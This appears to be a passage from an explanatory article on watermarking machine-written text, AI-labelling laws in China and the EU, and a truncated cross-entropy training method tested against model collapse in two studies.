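A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. In one common scheme, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. In 200 tokens of human text, about 100 would come from the favoured halves, usually between 86 and 114, so a text with 140 almost certainly has the watermark. Checking for the watermark requires the key, and thorough rewriting or translation can remove the pattern. According to *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), watermarks are not in wide use. People who run open models themselves can switch watermarking off.

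Since September 2025, China has required visible notices on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. This rule was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. The Act exempts tools that only help with standard editing, so some of the pages that Pew counted as AI-edited may not need a mark.

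These laws exist mainly to protect readers from deception, but they could also help developers filter training data. A mark is good evidence that a page is machine-written. An unmarked page may still be machine-written, because metadata disappears when someone copies a paragraph into a web form, and the rules don't cover text published before they took effect.

### A training method that ignores easy words

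Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing who wrote a page. The study later appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*, according to Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*. It starts from the observation that a model assigns unusually high probabilities to text it wrote itself. In ordinary training, a token to which the model gives probability p adds −log p to the loss. The new method, truncated cross-entropy, skips the tokens that the model already predicts confidently:

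loss = −log p if p ≤ 0.9, and 0 if p > 0.9

The same idea works for a bell curve. Suppose each round's samples have 10% less variance than they should because the generator produces typical values too often. If the program discards the 10% of values closest to the centre, the variance of the rest is about 11% higher, which cancels the loss. Discarding too many makes the curve wider every round, so the threshold has to be set for the particular generator.

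The team tested the method on small Llama and Gemma models, using a loop that resembled the web more closely than the *Nature* experiment did. In each round, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text, and the researchers added a new batch of human text. The human share fell from 100% to about a sixth over six stages. To measure what the models remembered, the researchers had them choose between a true and a false continuation of a passage, so guessing would score 50%. They counted a model as failed if it scored below 75% on the oldest batch, which models had rewritten most often.

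The Llama model failed between the first and second rewriting with ordinary training, and after about three rewritings with the new method. The paper's claim that models can tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data comes from this result, although its conclusion gives the figure as 1.7. Both figures compare how many times models had rewritten the same text, so they don't show that a developer could safely use 2.3 times as large a share of AI text from the web.

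The method may just be a better way to fine-tune these models, whether or not the text is synthetic. On Wikipedia text, it raised the Llama model's average over three tests by 1.7 points after five rounds with synthetic text, and by 1.9 points when all the text was human. The slower loss of facts from the oldest batch is better evidence of protection against collapse. The experiments also used one model at a time, and it is unclear whether a model is equally confident about text from the many other models whose output is on the web.

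*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested the same remedy in a different loop. In each of five rounds, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3,000 questions and then trained on its own answers. With ordinary training, its accuracy on separate multiple-choice questions hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it became too confident. Accuracy fell from 87% to 80% among the fifth of the questions on which it was most confident, so measuring only overall accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

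Truncated cross-entropy prevented the overconfidence, but it did not clearly make the model better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. The loop caused most of the problem by training the model on every answer twice and by cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling. Because of this cutoff, the sampler always chose the top token when that token had a probability of at least 95%, which was the case for 73% of the tokens at the start and 90% by the end.

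When Sumit and colleagues used plain sampling and trained on each answer only once, the variety of the model's answers stayed flat over the rounds. They ran this version only once, but the result fits the mathematics. On average, training a model on its own plain samples does not push it in any particular direction, because each token appears about as often as the model already predicts. Developers can choose these settings for data they generate themselves, but they cannot control how other people's chatbots produced the text on the web.
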